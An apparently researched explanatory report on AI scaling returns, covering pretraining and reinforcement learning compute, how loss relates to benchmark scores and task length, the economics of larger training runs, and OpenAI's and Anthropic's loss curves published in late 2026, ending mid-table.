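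OpenAI has not said how many FLOP the run used. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days, without a source, and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If the 100,000 GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, each capable of about $2.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, then at 30 to 50% utilisation the run used between $5.8\times10^{26}$ and $1.3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. This is roughly 30 to 60 times GPT-4's compute, and the low end is about the same as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5.

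You had not expected a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027, and Astra's may have reached that level a few months early. It was still small by OpenAI's old naming convention, under which GPT-5 would have used about $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP and GPT-6 100 times that. The next step may be larger, as Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to use 400,000 GPUs for its next model.

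According to Clark, results on the tests OpenAI ran during pretraining improved more between the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra than they had between Sol and its predecessor. If so, larger pretraining runs were again producing visible gains after a pause of more than a year. But OpenAI's successful forecasts for GPT-4 were of loss, and Clark gave no figures for loss or compute, so the remark can't be used to calculate a rate of return.

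### What reinforcement learning buys

The scaling of reinforcement learning has a much shorter record than that of pretraining. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer software can check. An attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then uses the difference from the average:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct attempt scores 0.75 and each incorrect one scores −0.25. The training software adjusts the parameters to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Otherwise, it still gets only one score for an attempt of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token.

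Developers at first used very little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of it to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the amount it had used for pretraining. Epoch AI assumes the figure was between 1% and 30% for OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

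The first large public study of the returns is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who did much of the work at Meta. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GB200 time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. A pass rate cannot rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

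$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ units of compute, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, $B$ was about 2 for the best recipe, which means the model has made 20% of the gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Almost all of the gain therefore comes within about a hundredfold range of compute, and beyond that range the pass rate depends far more on the ceiling than on the amount of compute.

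Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Calculating the final layer's outputs with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches of problems and longer chains of reasoning also raised it, but both slowed progress at first, so a recipe that looked best after a short run sometimes did worse after a long one. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over attempts, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

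They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. This extrapolated by only a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of about 10,000. The run was also small by frontier standards, since even at the chips' full speed, 100,000 GPU-hours is about $9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

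Later work casts some doubt on how well the ceiling can be estimated. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most runs with limited compute end long before the curve levels off, and in the range they cover, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. The S-curve implies a ceiling below 100%, whereas the line implies no ceiling until the model solves every problem. Both accurately predicted pass rates in mathematics at up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning.

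In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which matched the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. A better base model thus makes reinforcement learning more productive, an effect that the simple sum of two logarithms leaves out. This gives developers another reason to resume larger pretraining runs once they have used up the reinforcement learning gains that take little compute.

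### Ord's case for poor returns

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that those easy gains were already nearly gone. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both plot the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute over about a 100-fold range. One varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies inference compute, which the model uses to work on each answer.

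Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it roughly half as much, from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1's training and continuing into o3's supports this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

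To compare this with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than its predecessor. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain, matching the improvement from one of these models to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

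Ord did not think the laboratories were foolish to invest in reinforcement learning. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested they were for Grok 4, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 that would add little to the total. After that, he thought, most gains would have to come from letting models work longer on each answer, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

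If 100 times more pretraining is worth as much as a million times more reinforcement learning, as Ord's figures suggest, then $r$ is a third of $p$, and the budget formula gives reinforcement learning a third as much compute as pretraining. At the 1% level of 2024, the next FLOP of reinforcement learning was worth about 33 times as much as one of pretraining. So even on Ord's pessimistic numbers, OpenAI was right to shift compute toward reinforcement learning, and he and Epoch AI disagree mostly about how soon that shift should end.

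Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there was little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods could also make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the slope for ScaleRL was more than twice that for GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, so its early charts may show unusually inefficient training.

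Small changes in slope greatly change how much compute a given gain requires. If the slope doubles, the number of tenfold increases needed halves, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold and his million-fold increase becomes 1,000-fold. A 1,000-fold increase is still large, but a developer could reach it over several years. Epoch AI conceded that the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than those for o1 or o3, so nobody knows whether the steeper slope would hold at the scale of o1 or o3.

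Epoch AI also disputed that inference would remain expensive, estimating that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Falling costs help users who can wait, but not a laboratory that wants the best possible model now. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning often works by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that more inference is frequently the cheaper way to solve a problem already within a model's reach.

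The models released in 2026 have not settled the argument about slopes. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Franzen, which fits poorly with Ord's broader suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. But Ord's claim about slopes concerned only reinforcement learning, and Astra also had a much larger pretraining run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both kinds of training, and OpenAI has not published how it divided the compute between them.

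## What a small fall in loss is worth: research from 2023 to 2026

Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, training with ten times GPT-4's compute lowers the loss by 0.028, or 1.5%. Customers pay for correct answers, working programs and finished jobs, and there is no fixed rate for converting a lower loss into any of these. Research since 2023 suggests that a small fall in loss can matter a lot, especially on long tasks where one mistake ruins the result. But the benefit probably doesn't grow tenfold each time the cost does, so whether a larger run is profitable depends on how many people can use the model and how soon a cheaper model matches it.

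### From loss to a benchmark score

One way to judge a gap in loss is by how much text it takes to notice it. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) imagine an ideal judge who sees the probabilities that two models give to each token and must decide which model predicts better. The average number of tokens the judge needs for a 5% error rate is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. A difference of 0.028 therefore takes about 95 tokens, or roughly a paragraph.

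That gap is an average over all text, so a large improvement on rare tokens barely changes it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only 0.0029. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same change.

Loss also depends on how confident a model is, so a less accurate model can have a lower loss. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. By their formula, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

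Forecasters usually get from compute to a benchmark score in two steps. They predict the loss with a scaling law, then fit a curve to the losses and scores of existing models and read off the score at the predicted loss. The curve is normally S-shaped, because scores start near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%:

$$S(L) = b + \frac{A}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $b + A$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model has made half of the possible gain over guessing, and $k$ sets the steepness of the curve. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical four-choice tests with $b = 0.25$, $A = 0.75$ and $k = 50$. The losses are the refit's values for GPT-4's compute and ten times that.

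| Midpoint $L_0$ | Score at a loss of 1.901 | Score at a loss of 1.873 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 94.0% | 98.4% | 4.4 points |
| 1.89 | 52.4% | 77.5% | 25.1 points |
| 1.83 | 27.1% | 32.8% | 5.7 points |

The same fall in loss can thus raise the score by 4 points or by 25, depending on where the midpoint lies. This is one reason the second step is less reliable than the first. If every existing model scores near the level of guessing, the data give little indication of where the midpoint is. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about nine points. Outsiders also often lack measured losses. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such a curve to scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, but had to calculate each model's loss from its size and training data.

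Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. In their 2026 review of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues describe evidence that models trained on the same text to equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Commercial developers rarely keep the text the same, because they keep trying to improve it.

### How often the fits fail

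The best-known failures are sudden jumps in task scores. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that models did no better than chance on some tasks until they reached a certain scale, then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring could create such jumps. If an answer needs ten correct tokens, raising the success rate per token from 80% to 90% raises the score from 11% to 35%. Later studies found that finer measures remove some jumps but not all.

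Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how common irregular results are. The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), had found that loss predicts the average score over many tasks. Individually, only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly.

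The text used to measure the loss also changed the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering task called CoQA. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when the loss was measured on program code. The paper also compared its results with another group's on ten shared tasks, and the trends looked different on three. On one of these, the trend was missing from the other group's results only because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

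Scaling can still improve performance on the tasks outside the 39%. A task that follows a steep S-curve, for example, counts as irregular here because the rise is hard to predict from small models. But a forecaster can't assume that a particular benchmark will follow the loss.

### Repeated attempts at written answers

None of those 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tasks that do. They used Pythia, a family of eight openly documented models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested versions saved at different points in training. The test consisted of 128 problems from GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics, and 128 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model passed a problem if at least one of its $k$ attempts was right.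 Adapting OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding ability, they fitted

$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = E_k + F_k\,C^{-a_k}$$

where $E_k$ is a floor and all three constants depend on the number of attempts. On GSM8K, the exponent $a_k$ rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Ten times more pretraining compute therefore removes 24% of the reducible part when the model gets one attempt, and 58% when it gets 10,000. On MATH, the exponent reached 0.58. The value of a larger pretraining run thus depends on how people use the model, and it is higher where software can check thousands of answers and keep a correct one.

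The floor for a single attempt on GSM8K was about 2. Taken literally, this would limit any model to a pass rate of 14%. Later models have far exceeded that rate, so the floor reflects Pythia's training methods and data rather than a general limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues also hid the results of the model trained with the most compute, $2.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, and tried to predict them from models trained with less. With one or 100 attempts, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute but left out the hardest problems.

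A law based on the probability that a model gives to a correct reference solution had much steadier constants. They barely changed even when the law was fitted only to models trained with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute, although the law's forecasts of the pass rate were no more accurate overall. This probability is closely related to loss, but it is measured on text that matters for the task.

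### The best score a budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, relate pretraining compute directly to scores after post-training, without using loss. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve against the logarithm of compute so that 98% of models fall below it. The curve therefore estimates the score a developer can attain with good methods. The table gives the score on each curve at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

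| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some early drift |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

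Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next, up to March 2025. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many newer models scored above the curve.

Post-training probably explains much of this difference. Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. In those two areas, a developer can raise scores a lot without lowering the pretraining loss.

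These curves are useful for planning, but they don't isolate the effect of compute. Developers who can afford a large run usually also have better data and more experienced staff, so part of the rise along each curve may come from those advantages.

### One index from many benchmarks

Because averages are more regular than single tasks, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the capabilities index (ECI). Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. The index assumes that model $m$ scores

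$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $s_b$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Software adjusts all of these numbers together until the predicted scores match the known ones as closely as possible. A model can therefore get a rating even if nobody has run it on most of the benchmarks. If $s_b$ is 1, a score of 88% places a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% places it one unit below, so the two models are three units apart.

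The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every $s_b$ leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI first rated GPT-5 at 2.7 and later rated the same model at 150. The spacing between models also depends on the choice of S-curve, since another curve could fit the scores about as well while widening some gaps and narrowing others. The evidence for the ranking of models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a ten-point gain today equals a ten-point gain two years ago.

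*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of points, which looks like steady progress, but the same models' loss falls by less each time. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord instead uses accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 scaling law, accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling it takes about a million times more compute.

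None of these units has an inherent value. Comparing index scores with the losses OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 can show whether one predicts the other, but not what either is worth to a customer.

### Small gains on long tasks

The length of a task has a more obvious value, since employers often pay for work by the hour. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains per step compound into large gains in length. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and one error ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The length it completes with probability $s$ is therefore

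$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it halves the error rate and so roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

Halving the failure rate may still take a great deal of compute. Fogelson and colleagues consider an answer of $T$ tokens from a model whose reducible loss is $R$ per token. If each token is an independent chance to fail, the model gets the whole answer right with probability $e^{-RT}$, and when $RT$ is small the failure rate is about $RT$. Halving the failure rate then means halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute under the published Chinchilla constants and 49 times under the refit.

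With the refit, ten times the compute multiplies the length by 1.5. A model that manages 69 steps would reach 104 after one tenfold increase, 157 after two and 236 after three. Each increase adds more steps than the last, even though it lowers loss by less. But the length still rises much more slowly than compute, so the exponential growth in task length that METR has measured over time requires rapidly growing compute or steadily better methods.

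Sinha and colleagues' formula assumes that success per step is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their experiments contradict the first assumption. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% per turn, the chance of a correct total would take 69 turns to fall to 50%, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it fell below 50% within 15.

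One cause was the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters did this, although they stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the record was correct. Reasoning models did not have this weakness.

Another test measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 9,750 steps. DeepSeek's V3 could not get past six without writing out its working, whereas R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3's base model, exceeded 100. By the formula above, a gain of that size from pretraining alone would take millions of times more compute. Reasoning uses more compute for each answer,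 but this is still strong evidence that pretraining is not the most efficient way to make long tasks reliable.

The second assumption makes the formula too pessimistic, because a programming agent can run tests, notice a bug and fix it. If it fixes half of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.5%, and the length doubles without any improvement in the underlying model.

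Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model never fails on half of all tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the rest. Its average success per step is 99%, but it completes more than half of all tasks, however long they are. The compounding argument is right that single-step scores can hide large gains, but average success per step isn't enough to calculate their size.

### When a larger run pays

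A larger training run is worthwhile if the value of the added capability exceeds the added cost. Let $V$ be what a model earns over its useful life, after the cost of serving it, and let $K$ be the cost of the last run. At constant prices, a developer that already has the old model should train a new one with ten times the compute if

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} > 10K.$$

For the step after that, the right-hand side becomes $100K$. Suppose a run of GPT-4's size costs $100 million. The next step costs $1 billion and lowers the loss by 0.028, at about $36 million per thousandth. The one after costs $10 billion and lowers it by 0.019, at about $540 million per thousandth, 15 times as much.

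Measuring gains by task length makes the comparison more favorable, but cost still grows faster than value. If a model's value is proportional to the length of task it can complete, each tenfold increase in cost raises value by about 50%. To grow as fast as cost, value would have to rise with roughly the 5.6th power of task length.

A model's value doesn't have to keep pace with its training cost at every step, because a developer can spread that fixed cost over all its customers. If the old model would earn $10 billion, a $1 billion run pays for itself by raising earnings by a little over 10%. The $10 billion run would then have to nearly double earnings. A developer with many customers can therefore have good reason to take the next step even if the one after it looks unprofitable. Serving costs also matter, as GPT-4.5's high price showed.

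Value can also jump at a threshold, and loss curves don't show where such thresholds are. An agent that completes a job 60% of the time may save little, because someone still has to check all of its work. Once it is reliable enough to work alone, it may save the whole cost of the job.

Prices also change. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that diminishing returns are bearable only while hardware, algorithms and engineering keep making compute cheaper. Lu considers a developer that uses the same physical resources every year. With the refit's exponent in Lu's formula, the reducible loss after ten years falls to 65% of its initial level if efficiency never improves, and to 35% if efficiency doubles every 16 months. Efficiency gains make further scaling more affordable, but rivals with less money benefit from them too.

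### Whether cheaper models catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that "meek" models, those trained on small budgets, will eventually come close to the best ones. They imagine two developers that each start with $1,000. One always spends $1,000 on a run, while the other spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from hardware that becomes 1.4 times more efficient per year and algorithms that become 2.8 times more efficient. After $t$ years, the gap between their losses is

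$$\Delta L = A\left[(g_h g_a)^t C_0\right]^{-b} - A\left[(g_i g_h g_a)^t C_0\right]^{-b}$$

where $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, $C_0$ is the initial compute and $b$ is 0.155. The gap first widens because the richer developer's loss falls faster. It peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the richer developer has little reducible loss left to remove while the poorer one is still improving.

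Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap appeared constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute, because Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The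 example still shows that better methods and data can outweigh a severalfold advantage in compute, but it does not rule out that more compute would have helped Llama.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hooker's claim and found that whether it holds depends on the task. Over the period their data covers, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to about 94% on the hardest MATH problems. On MMLU-Pro it reached 52% by the end, and larger models kept a clear lead. A small network can learn a method for solving problems, but it probably has less room to store facts than a large one.

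In another reply, the MIT group behind the meek models argument (Fogelson and colleagues) showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. The gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and task length grows much faster than that. The table shows both loss and task length under the original assumptions, taking the error per step to be proportional to the reducible loss.

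| Years | Richer developer's budget | Gap in loss | Richer developer's task length, as a multiple of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

After 15 years the gap in loss has almost disappeared, but the richer developer's model can complete tasks 19 times as long. Which measure matters depends on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues describe one programmer who checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, and another who wants to hand over the longest possible project. A cheap model will eventually satisfy the first programmer, while the second will keep finding uses for a better one. The first is like a chess player who gains nothing from a supercomputer because a phone can already beat the world champion.

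Both papers assume that improvements in methods reach everyone. If leading developers keep their best methods secret, cheaper models will take longer to catch up. A small lead can also be worth a lot where the best model wins the whole contract. Gundlach and colleagues doubted that their argument applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, because these models can learn things that are not in human text.

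Reaching the last row of the table would also require spending $195 billion on a single run. Fogelson and colleagues therefore treat revenue as an especially important measure of capability. If revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for ever larger runs, the richer developer will have to slow its spending, and the gap in compute may begin to close.

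## November and December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that pretraining had brought a drastic jump, as large as any the team had seen between versions. This was the first public sign that gains from pretraining had resumed after the reported plateau of 2024. Google gave no loss or compute figure, and Vinyals also credited better post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the model at 154 on the capabilities index, slightly above GPT-5's 150, but the score reflects both pretraining and post-training, so it can't confirm his claim about pretraining.

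OpenAI published a measured loss curve for its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both curves show loss still falling, and faster in 2026 than before. Neither shows each model's training compute, so they are much better evidence that pretraining kept improving than that it followed a scaling law.

### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, the same kind of text it had used to forecast GPT-4's loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

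The essay gives rounded values for a few models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, gives more precise values for others. The table's last column converts each loss to perplexity.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
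| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These losses are far below the roughly 1.9 that the refitted Chinchilla law gives for GPT-4's compute, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary web text. The differences between models are more informative than the losses themselves. Under Gundlach and colleagues' rule, an ideal judge would need about 78 tokens of this code to tell GPT-4.5 from GPT-4, and only about 15 to tell the internal model from GPT-4.

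OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for almost three years after GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which OpenAI's later models did not match until about GPT-5.5, in 2026. Loss then fell quickly, and GPT-6.2's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, more than three times the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The internal model's loss is another 0.029 lower.

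In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's points, leaving out the internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact multiple deserves little weight because it rests on 13 models and they estimated the date of the break from the same data. According to 机器之心, METR's range was about 4 to 10 times.

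OpenAI mostly wasn't training larger models during the flat stretch, so the stretch is not evidence against the scaling law. Transformer had explained in 2025 why OpenAI could not easily keep to its old pattern of hundredfold steps. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100 chips for months. Taking such a step every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI called unrealistic. A step every three years requires about fivefold annual growth. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) also reads the bend in 2026 as the end of a two-year stall in OpenAI's pretraining.

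The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka took the graph as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects the large laboratories to keep investing in this unglamorous work. He is right about where the curve stood in November 2026. But the people who complained of a plateau in 2024 also had reason to, because GPT-4o's base model was barely better than GPT-4's at predicting OpenAI's code.

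### The abilities at each level

Pachocki also claims that this number tracks the arrival of new abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively by writing out intermediate steps, which later made reasoning models possible. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

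He also discusses the earlier models GPT-2, which he calls arguably the first to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. He left both off the graph because they were trained on so little code that their loss on code would be a poor measure of their general ability.

The sequence is suggestive, but any quantity that improved over the same years would show a similar pattern. Chip counts, revenue and benchmark scores also reached new levels shortly before the mathematical results. Mowshowitz makes this objection, accepting Pachocki's account but doubting that it shows the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. OpenAI had also been improving its reinforcement learning throughout, and mathematics is one of the subjects where that helps most.

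Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, which limits the list's use for forecasting. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. A stronger test would be to name beforehand an ability and the loss at which it should appear, as OpenAI did with coding scores before GPT-4.

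### Microsoft's model on the same test

Soon afterwards, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the base model of MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the statement, which thezvi reprints, he said the two companies' numbers were directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test text.

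This is the only published comparison of base models from different companies on the same frontier test. It shows that a second developer, Microsoft, could reach a loss well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, which would be surprising if the low losses of 2026 came from something peculiar to OpenAI's training. However, Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI with unusual access to its technology, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. A result from Google or Meta would be more independent.

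### Claude's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling law paper, replied to Pachocki by publishing the loss curve for Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz had thought Anthropic might have to wait to publish until 14 December, when American securities law's restrictions on newly listed companies would ease.

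The following values come from 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, and it measures models after post-training.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
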